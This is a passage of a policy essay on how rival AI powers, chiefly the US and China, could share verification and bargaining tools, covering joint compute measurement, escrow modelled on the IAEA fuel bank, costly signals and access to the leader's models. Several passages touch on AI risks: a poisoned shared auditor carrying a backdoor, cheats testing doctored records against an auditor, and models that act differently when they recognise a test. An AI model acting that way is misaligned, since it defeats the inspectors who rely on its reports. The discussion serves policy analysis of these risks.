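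The study compares the risks of each kind of cooperation qualitatively and does not measure what each would achieve. Its judgement applies most clearly to research. Two laboratories could research chip counting without exposing either country's data centres, but inspectors would eventually have to install the resulting tools in a real one. The study acknowledges that they could then see its hardware and security systems. Some proposed devices would reduce this problem by working without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor.

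The backdoor risk may be more serious for an AI auditor than for the British and Norwegian box. Choosing among ten boxes at random protects against someone who has altered one of them. But if a partner has poisoned the training of a shared auditor, every copy will have the same flaw, and inspectors who take one apart will find millions or billions of learned numbers rather than a suspicious circuit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, but that would also give every laggard and potential cheat a permanent copy. Each side could instead train its own auditor from a common specification and act only on findings that both auditors reported, though a cheat would then need to fool only one of them.

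### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in September that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal came during a dispute over whether Chinese companies were using American models' outputs to copy them.

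The first session of the US–China AI dialogue took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, that the first session covered AI's risks and benefits, and that the next was due by the end of November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report that both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents after Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

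The channel is for warnings, and neither government has explained much about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Shortly before the November summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the channel could still be useful because it requires only that the two countries recognise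 a shared vulnerability, not that they trust each other.

Bessent raised expectations slightly in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this would be coordination on protocols, with some overlap into evaluations. Each country would describe how it tests its models but keep testing them separately.

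The results made public in November came mainly from the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the two countries' November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum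 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Neither government has announced plans to share a verification or bargaining tool with the other, or to build one together. They have not published a way to check the promise about military decisions, and it is hard to see how existing tools could check it. An inspector might confirm that a command system has a button for human approval, but not that the officer pressing it had time to consider the decision.

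American policy on components is moving away from joint development. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the presidents left open. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can license is Nvidia's H200. Bessent called it second-tier and argued in the same interview that American laboratories need to keep their lead. A Chinese official weighing an American proposal to build a tool together would have to consider whether the next export rule might stop the project.

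Experts who discussed the dialogue at the Brookings Institution in October mostly recommended small steps. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes technical exchanges on shared problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a closed environment that can contain one. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. A joint experiment could supply some of that data before the countries agree on a limit, although the 1988 experiment took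 place fourteen years after the limit on nuclear tests was agreed.

China may be close enough to the United States in AI to be a useful partner. The same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Chinese engineers could therefore contribute to a joint auditor and judge for themselves whether it worked. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, a laggard that is only just behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. Such a country could help build a verification tool but might not accept the limits the tool was meant to check.

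### An AI version of the 1988 experiment

The two governments could start with something small, such as measuring how much computation goes into training a model. The total is

number of chips × speed of each chip × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' full speed that the training actually uses. Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for ten days. At full speed they would perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. If an outsider knows only that utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10²³ to 4.3 × 10²³. Utilisation plays the same part here as the rock under Semipalatinsk did in the seismic estimates, since it varies from site to site and outsiders can only guess at it.

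Each country could train a small, unimportant model in one of its data centres while the other measured the run with its own instruments. One team might rely on electricity use and another on traffic between the chips. Both would then compare their estimates with the host's complete record and correct their methods. The chips could be old, and neither side would have to hand over a model. If the methods worked, engineers from the two countries could build a common instrument and give each government copies.

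Utilisation is a commercial secret because it shows how good a company's engineers are. For real training runs, the instrument could follow the British and Norwegian design and show only whether the total was above or below an agreed limit. A host might still cheat by deliberately running the calibration inefficiently, so that later runs would seem smaller. To guard against this, the partners would have to repeat the measurement at several sites and vary the selection. The instrument would work only in declared data centres, just as CORRTEX could measure only announced tests.

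## Escrow: the nuclear fuel bank and proposals for AI

Joint development gives the laggard its own copy of a tool, but a leader may refuse to build its best tools with a rival. The leader could leave a copy of a tool with a third party, which would release it if the leader cut the laggard off (access escrow). It could also deposit something valuable that it forfeits if it breaks its promise (bond escrow). Access escrow limits the harm that a broken promise would do to the laggard, while bond escrow gives the leader a reason to keep the promise. The closest working example of access escrow is a store of uranium in Kazakhstan. Bond escrow for AI is still a proposal.

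### A reserve of reactor fuel

Most countries with nuclear power buy enriched uranium from abroad. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to between 2% and 5% for most power reactors. A country can justify building its own enrichment plant by saying that foreign suppliers might cut it off for political reasons. But with fairly small changes, the same plant can make material for bombs, as Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality*. The founders of the fuel bank wanted to remove this justification by guaranteeing a supply of last resort.

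In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, if governments gave another $100 million. The United States contributed $50 million, the European Union about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010). The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan later agreed to host it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after NTI's offer.

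The IAEA owns the 90 tonnes of fuel in the bank. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that this is typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times, and that donors pledged enough money to cover costs until 2036. The IAEA estimates that the fuel could power a large city for three years, which would give a country some time to find another supplier.

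The IAEA will sell uranium from the bank to a member country if:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the country cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest report on inspections found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there; and
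- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection.

The country must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank and promise to use the uranium only as reactor fuel. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and has to keep the board informed.

Governments that export uranium often keep the right to approve its later transfer. According to Rauf (2015), some wanted to keep this right over uranium in the bank, but IAEA officials objected that the bank's assurance would not be credible if a supplier could block a release. They insisted on buying uranium without such conditions. This is the most useful precedent for AI, because the leader would also have to give up its veto when it made the deposit, before any dispute arose.

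Other countries could still keep a recipient from getting usable fuel. Kazakhstan has no coast, so the uranium has to leave by rail through Russia or China, and Russia is a major supplier of enriched uranium. The IAEA has transit agreements with both countries, and the Russian one forbids interference with the cargo. The recipient also needs someone to turn the uranium into fuel rods. The news agency Trend pointed out that few countries can do this and that none of them had guaranteed to help.

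### Why some countries distrusted the bank

Some early supporters of a fuel bank wanted countries to give up enrichment in return for access. Developing countries objected, and many remained suspicious after the condition was dropped, as Horner recounts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. In November 2009, eight of the IAEA board's 35 members voted against a similar reserve at Angarsk in Russia. The 2010 plan stated that countries would not have to give up enrichment to draw on the bank. No country voted against it, but six abstained, including Brazil and Argentina, which had their own enrichment programmes.

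Iran, which was not on the board, called the bank "a new problem", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. Iran's enrichment worried other governments most, but Iran could not have drawn on the bank because the IAEA was investigating its nuclear programme. An AI escrow could easily have the same flaw. If the laggard loses its right to the tool whenever someone questions its conduct, the escrow will fail in the kind of dispute that might lead to an attack. Harvey notes that the IAEA's board could dismiss a spurious accusation by majority vote, but the accused country would have to wait for the vote.

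In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, criticised an earlier draft that let a country qualify if its supply had failed for reasons that were not technical or commercial. Goldschmidt doubted that the Director General could judge the reasons, because the IAEA does not know what fuel contracts contain and the parties usually leave disputes to arbitrators, who can take months or years. The final wording, "exceptional circumstances", avoids the question of motive but leaves an anxious country with little idea of what would count. Goldschmidt also wanted stricter conditions, including a finding that the IAEA had no sign of undeclared nuclear activities. That would have reassured suppliers but given the IAEA another ground for refusing a request.

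The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened. The bank's planners expected countries to use it rarely, so this is not a failure. But it means no Director General has had to release fuel against a powerful supplier's wishes. It is also hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium. Harvey expected it to reassure countries that only wanted electricity, but to have no effect on those that wanted prestige or the ability to build a bomb.

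### An access escrow for an AI tool

Uranium can be stored for many years, and one supplier's is as good as another's. An AI tool, however, goes out of date quickly, and the laggard wants the leader's version because nobody else has one as good. An AI escrow would therefore need regular updates as well as rules for release.

The leader and the laggard would first have to agree on what to deposit. The model weights are useless without the software that runs them, and a negotiating delegate or an auditor also depends on the instructions, databases and other programs around the model. The laggard would need chips too. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so one running copy needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most governments could find 25 chips, but using the tool in many negotiations and inspections at once would take far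 more. A laggard with the weights but no chips would be like a country with uranium but no one to make it into fuel rods, so the third party could reserve some chips for the laggard.

The laggard also has to know that the deposit is the real tool. The third party could run the deposited copy on tasks chosen by the laggard and compare the answers with those from the leader's live service. If a weaker substitute would answer 5% of tasks differently, a test of 60 random tasks would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of exposing it. The test would show that the deposit matched the service the laggard had been using, but it would not rule out a better version that the leader used privately.

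The leader would have to put each new version into escrow on the day it started using that version. With only yearly updates, the leader could wait until the deposited copy was eleven months old before cutting the laggard off. A missed update should trigger a release of the deposit, because a leader planning a cut-off would probably start by letting it go out of date.

Goldschmidt's objection is a reason to base the other triggers on what has happened, regardless of why. For example, the third party could release the tool after the laggard had gone 14 days without working access. The leader might worry that the laggard would disconnect itself to get the weights, but the third party could check by trying the laggard's accounts from its own territory. The laggard might also provoke a cut-off, for instance by using the tool to plan an attack. The leader could then have 30 days to ask a panel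 to stop the release, which would go ahead unless the panel agreed.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a UN precedent for a rule of this kind. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, if a party to the nuclear deal complained, sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a country could not use its veto to stop them from returning. In an AI escrow, the same rule would prevent the leader from blocking a release by delaying the panel.

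Release could also come in two stages. The third party would first run the tool for the laggard on the reserved chips, and would hand over the weights only if the cut-off lasted, say, six months. The leader could end the first stage by restoring access, but it could not recover the weights once the laggard had copied them.

### Splitting the key

Several governments or organisations can share the role of third party. The leader can encrypt the deposit and give each of them a share of the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number that marks where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number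 of shares needed to three, and more complicated curves require more.

Suppose the leader, the laggard and three neutral countries each hold one of five shares. The leader refuses to use its share, and the laggard is always willing to use its own. For the table, also suppose that each neutral country independently has a 90% chance of helping when a release is justified and a 10% chance when it is not.

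| Shares needed | Neutral countries the laggard must persuade | Chance that a justified release works | Chance of an unjustified release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One | 99.9% | 27% |
| 3 | Two | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring three shares works well for both sides because neither the laggard nor the leader can get its way without two of the neutral countries. The escrow is also more reliable than any one of those countries, though in practice they would not act independently, since a leader strong enough to pressure one could probably pressure all three. The laggard should therefore look for holders with different allies and trading partners. Rivals can sometimes find a custodian that both might accept. In June 2026, for example, Kazakhstan came up as a possible custodian of Iran's own uranium in a deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile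 May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*.

The five parties can also generate the key together, so that nobody ever has all of it. They publish the half that can only encrypt and keep shares of the half that decrypts, so the leader can lock each new version without issuing new shares. The laggard could even store the encrypted file at home. No one could then block its delivery, as Russia or China might block a train carrying fuel from Kazakhstan. But the laggard would have the file for good, and if the decryption key ever leaked, it could open every version it had stored.

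Escrow suits verification tools better than bargaining tools. A laggard that obtained the leader's negotiating delegate could practise against it thousands of times and learn when it concedes. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to switch to a different delegate, leaving the laggard with a copy of one the leader no longer used. Sharing an auditor also carries a risk, since a cheat could test doctored records on it, but the leader would still want both sides to use the same auditor.

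### Signals that cost something

Patell and Guest, of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would refrain from "trampling" them (destroying them as independent states) even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They do not discuss sharing tools, but a promise to keep sharing them raises the same commitment problem.

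A leader can easily make promises it doesn't intend to keep, so the paper looks at signals that involve some loss for the leader. It uses four types from earlier work on international relations, which differ in when the leader bears the loss and whether it can avoid the loss by keeping its promise.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
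|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would cost the leader its reputation if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Assets in escrow that the leader gets back if it keeps its word |

The examples of troops and bases come from the study of threats, where a country wants to show that it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs do not work for promises of restraint. A restrained leader will pay to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive leader will pay more, because it also expects to profit from its advantage later. Suppose either leader would lose 50 if attacked, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 from using its advantage against its rival. The restrained leader will spend up to 50 on a signal that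 prevents the attack, and the aggressive one up to 150. Any signal too expensive for the aggressive leader is also too expensive for the restrained one, so the spending cannot show the rival that a leader is restrained. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them whatever it does.

A country leading in AI that makes a public pledge faces a penalty only if it breaks its word, but Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would be severe enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments can punish a country that cheats by refusing to deal with it in future, but that would matter little if it no longer needed them. A British scheme for nuclear fuel, called the "enrichment bond", has a similar weakness. Supplier governments promise in advance to license exports if the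 IAEA certifies that the buyer has met its obligations. Despite the name, the supplier deposits nothing, and Harvey points out that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise. The supplier would only appear to have acted for political reasons.

Reducible costs avoid this weakness because the leader has already handed over something it wants back. In Patell and Guest's formal model, both friendly and aggressive leaders make the deposit and keep their word if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. The rival still can't tell whether the leader is friendly, but it doesn't need to, because the deposit restrains an aggressive leader as well.

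In this model, the leader also loses its deposit if the rival attacks. This raises the cost of war to the leader, but real governments would probably reject the rule, since a rival could make them forfeit a large sum by attacking.

### Shifting power and changing intentions

AI makes all these signals harder to believe. Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A signal has to restrain the leading country even after that country gains its advantage, when it may be so rich and strong that a burden that looks heavy today no longer matters. A country's behavior while others can resist it may also be a poor guide to what it would do once they could not.

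The type shift problem is that the leader's intentions can change. Elections bring in new people, and those already in power may want more once they see that they could get it. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival refrains from attacking only if p is at most c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is the rival's loss from war and V is its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks when the chance is above 10%. The calculation assumes that a leader that turned aggressive would trample the rival despite what it would lose by doing so. A deposit large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might come to power would solve this problem too, but nobody can know in advance how large that is.

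Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If a rival doubts that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it, a weaker signal might be enough to keep the rival from attacking. The promise may also not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

They also describe steps that the United States could take sooner, which they judge weak on their own but think might reassure a rival if several were combined. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations. A stronger approach would be to make trampling impossible, for example with AI systems that always refused to help with it. But no one can yet build a system that reliably refuses, and a rival would have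 trouble confirming that the United States had no other systems hidden. Even a system that did refuse might help design a successor that would not.

### Chips held abroad

The deposit in an escrow could be money, other assets or computing power. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties, the first of which is when to return the deposit. If the leader gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Their most practical answer is a deposit that the leader can use but never gets back. The leader could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely to train models or serve customers. If the leader broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the deposit a set time after the leader reaches some milestone in AI, which would give rivals a period of relative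 safety to negotiate or catch up.

The second difficulty is the size of the deposit. Voters may reject a large one, and an aggressive government may be willing to sacrifice a small one. Economic growth adds to the problem, because a sum that seems enormous now could seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are not scarce in that sense. If a leader keeps 20% of its chips abroad and then doubles the number at home each year, the share abroad falls to 11% after one year and 6% after two. The agreement would have to fix the share of chips abroad, so that the number held there grows with the total. The laggard would also need verification tools to count the leader's chips at home.

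Finally, a leader strong enough to overpower its rival might also be able to take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it detected an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would have reasons to hesitate, because it would earn money from the data centres and would be defying the most powerful country in the world on another country's behalf. If the leader only broke a promise to share software, rather than invading, the host might prefer to call for talks.

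Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept an arrangement like this today, and they do not claim that it should.

### How large the deposit must be

Their formal condition assumes that a leader that breaks its promise is certain to lose the deposit. If the host might hesitate or the leader might recover the chips, the chance of forfeiture has to enter the calculation. With D for the deposit, f for the chance that the leader loses it and G for the gain from breaking the promise, the promise holds if

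D × f > G

If the gain is 100 and the chance of forfeiture is 0.8, the deposit must be worth more than 125. If AI multiplies the gain by ten, the deposit must be worth more than 1,250. The same advance might also make the host easier to intimidate, which would lower the chance of forfeiture. If that chance fell to 0.4, the required deposit would double to 2,500, twenty times the original.

A promise to keep sharing a tool should require a smaller deposit than a promise not to conquer rivals, because the leader would gain much less by withdrawing an auditor than by conquest. The leader could also post a separate deposit for each update. If withholding one update would gain it 5, a deposit of a little over 6.25 is enough at the same 0.8 chance of forfeiture. This works only while no single update is decisive, because a deposit sized for ordinary updates would be smaller than the gain from withholding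 a decisive one.

### What a laggard has left after a cut-off

Access escrow addresses the laggard's fear of being cut off more directly than bond escrow does, because the laggard ends up with the tool. If the leader breaks its promise under a bond escrow, the host destroys the leader's chips, but the laggard still has no auditor. The laggard can also test an access escrow by asking the third party to rehearse a release every year. It can't test a bond escrow in the same way, because it can't observe how much the leader would gain by breaking its promise.

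The earlier example of fighting now or waiting shows how reliable an access escrow would need to be. Revocable access that closed the whole gap was worth only 0.38 to a laggard that was 70% sure it would last, against 0.40 from attacking. Suppose that after a cut-off the escrow would release a slightly older copy, which closed most of the gap. If e is the laggard's confidence that the escrow would work, waiting is worth

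0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × [0.415e + 0.19(1 − e)]

This reaches 0.40 when e is about 31%, so even a fairly doubtful escrow can be enough when it backs up access that will probably last. A bond could have the same effect by raising the laggard's confidence in the access itself from 70% to about 78%.

The released copy would need to stay useful only long enough for the laggard to fight or find a replacement, much as the fuel bank gives a country time to find another supplier. In the model, that is enough because the laggard can get as much by fighting while the copy still works as it would have got from continued peace. The leader can foresee this and has less reason to cut the laggard off. But the escrow then keeps the peace partly by preserving the laggard's ability to attack later, and a leader may not want to pay for that.

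An access escrow covers only the versions already in it, so the laggard also needs a bond to assure it that the leader will deposit the next one. The escrow and the bond could use the same chips. The leader would run its chips in a neutral country as usual. If it stopped depositing updates or cut the laggard off, it would forfeit the chips, and the host would let the laggard use them to run the last version in escrow. The host would need its own engineers and spare parts, since the leader would no longer help keep the data centre running. An American government would also have to make an exception to its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

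## Direct access to the leader's models: what can be withdrawn and what leaks

An escrow depends on a third party that both sides trust. The leader could avoid needing a third party by giving the laggard direct use of its AI models, over a network or as a copy. American companies sell network access in most of the world, and the main exceptions are rivals of the United States. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues' *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

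### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Dennis and colleagues describe three things a country ahead in AI could share: the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. They write mainly about poorer countries and mention rivals only briefly. They suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect such programmes to be riskier and politically harder than aid to friendly countries. They do not discuss bargaining or verification tools.

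Writers on AI policy distinguish between sharing benefits and sharing power. Benefits, such as aid or monitored use of a model, leave the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly where it was. That balance changes when the leader shares power itself, such as by handing over model weights or giving another country a veto over how the leader uses its most advanced systems. The distinction is blurred, since a large income that nobody can take back also gives the recipient influence.

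In Fearon's model, sharing benefits alone would not remove the laggard's motive for attack. The leader could give the laggard cheap medicines one year and demand a larger share of everything else the next, and the laggard would have to agree because it would be no better at fighting than before. To remove the motive, the leader has to share something that improves the laggard's position when talks fail, which is what the leader will be most reluctant to share.

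### What the leader can adjust

A leader that offers access has to choose many settings, and most of the choices that make the leader safer also make the tool less useful to the laggard.

| Setting | Safer for the leader | More useful to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A narrow model that only checks chip records | A general model that can also plan a negotiation |
| Version | One to three generations old | The version the leader uses itself |
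| Delivery | Over a network | A copy of the weights |
| Monitoring | The leader logs every request | The leader sees nothing |
| Volume | Slow, with few copies running at once | As many copies as the laggard has chips for |
| Behaviour | The model refuses some requests | The laggard can retrain it |
| Background | Nothing about how the model works | Full details of its training and testing |

A laggard could not tell a monitored delegate the worst terms it would accept without also telling the leader, so monitoring would make the delegate useless for negotiating. Monitoring would do less harm to an auditor, because both sides see its questions and report anyway, but the leader's logs would still need to leave out the records that the auditor read.

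An access agreement would have to specify the number of copies and their speed as well as the version of the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. If the leader can rehearse a negotiation 10,000 times against simulated opponents and the laggard can rehearse it only once, the leader has an advantage even if both use the same model.

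### What each side keeps after a cut-off

If the laggard uses the tool over a network, the leader can cut off access when the laggard cheats. But the leader can also cut it off when the laggard has kept every promise, so the access does little to reassure the laggard. Giving the laggard its own copy removes that risk, but the leader then can't withdraw the tool if the laggard cheats.

A small calculation shows how the two sides' interests conflict. Suppose an up-to-date tool is worth 1 per period to the laggard, and the weight on the future is 0.9, as before. Using the tool in all later periods is then worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the leader stops all service and updates, the laggard keeps whatever copy it holds, which retains a fraction r of its value from one period to the next. That copy is worth 0.9r ÷ (1 − 0.9r), and the leader has withdrawn the rest of the 9.

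| What the laggard holds | r | Value it keeps | Value the leader can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access only | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A copy that loses half its value each period | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| A copy that loses a tenth of its value each period | 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| A copy that never ages | 1 | 9 | 0 |

If the laggard could gain 5 by cheating, the threat of a cut-off would deter it in the first two rows but not in the last two. The last two columns always add up to 9, so anything that makes the laggard safer from a cut-off reduces the leader's leverage by the same amount.

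Some tools age faster than others. A program that counts chips or measures electricity use might work for years, so a copy would protect the laggard well and leave the leader with little to withdraw. A negotiating delegate loses value whenever its opponents improve. The leader could hand over a delegate's weights and still keep most of its leverage by controlling updates, so the weights alone would give the laggard little security.

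Both sides could accept an arrangement in which the laggard loses access if it cheats but keeps it if the leader cheats. Someone has to judge who broke the agreement, so neither a network connection nor a copy of the model can provide this alone. An access escrow gives that job to a third party. Without an escrow, the leader makes the judgment itself when it runs the service, and nobody makes it when the laggard has the weights.

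Revocable access can be credible when the leader would hurt itself by withdrawing it. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. American officials could stop at any time, but a collision would scatter debris in the path of American satellites too. A shared auditor might be similar if the leader needed it to keep inspecting the laggard's data centres. Access to a negotiating delegate would not have this protection, because the leader would usually do better against an opponent without one.

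Access can also leave the laggard worse off than if it had never been offered. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared AI may be more vulnerable if the provider breaks its promise, especially if the country had agreed not to develop competing models. In the earlier example, the laggard had a one-in-five chance of winning a later war without access. If it closed its own AI programme in return for access, its chance after a cut-off might be one in ten. Waiting would then be worth 0.10 after a broken promise, instead of 0.19. The laggard would need to be about 83% confident that equally good access would last, up from 78%.

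### Published weights

If the leader publishes the model's weights, it gives up all control. The laggard can download them without asking, and the leader cannot single it out for exclusion. The laggard's engineers can retrain the model if they dislike how it behaves and study it for hidden flaws, though they might not find them all.

Publishing a model also prevents the leader from attaching conditions such as inspections, since the laggard gets the model whether or not it agrees to them. Criminals and hostile governments can download it too. Dennis and colleagues point out that once a capability has spread widely, it may be practically impossible to recall if a safety problem appears. They recommend that developers at least start with "structured access", in which people use a system through an interface that limits what they can change. This is sensible protection against misuse, but a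 laggard that fears the leader would still be relying on the leader's interface.

Publishing suits some tools much better than others. Rivals might welcome a public program for counting chips, because everyone could check that it counted correctly. But publishing a strong negotiating delegate would mean publishing a strong general model, which people could use for many other purposes.

### How quickly a copy falls behind

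A single transfer helps for only a short time if the leader's tools are improving quickly. If their capability doubles every D months and the laggard receives the current version every u months, the leader's advantage is greatest just before an update, when it reaches

2^(u/D)

If the leader's tools double in capability every six months and the laggard only keeps its first copy, the leader's tools will be four times as capable as the laggard's after a year. With updates every three months, they would never be more than 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable.

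| Time between updates | Leader's largest advantage if capability doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 |

Delays in delivery also widen the gap. If officials take three months to approve each export, a laggard due a new version every three months is up to six months behind when the next one arrives, and the largest ratio rises from 1.4 to 2. To avoid this, an agreement would have to approve future versions in advance.

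The doubling times are invented, and nobody has measured how fast bargaining or verification tools improve. The best evidence on the pace of AI progress in general comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

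Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR thought AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, and said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

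These numbers measure how fast an index rises, not how fast a model's negotiating skill doubles, but they do affect the update schedule. If progress becomes twice as fast, the laggard needs updates twice as often to stay equally close to the leader. At 1.3 times the old pace, a three-month interval would have to shrink to about ten weeks, and at 3 times to one month. Two governments that had negotiated a schedule in 2025 would already have had to renegotiate it.

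The pace could also keep rising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times.

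If faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again, no fixed update schedule will keep the laggard close. If the doubling time fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, updates every three months would let the leader's advantage reach 1.4 times, then 2 times, then 4 times. The leader could instead promise an update whenever its best version pulled ahead of the laggard's by an agreed amount. That would limit the gap however fast research went, but the laggard would have to know how good the leader's best version was.

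### The version in the laboratory

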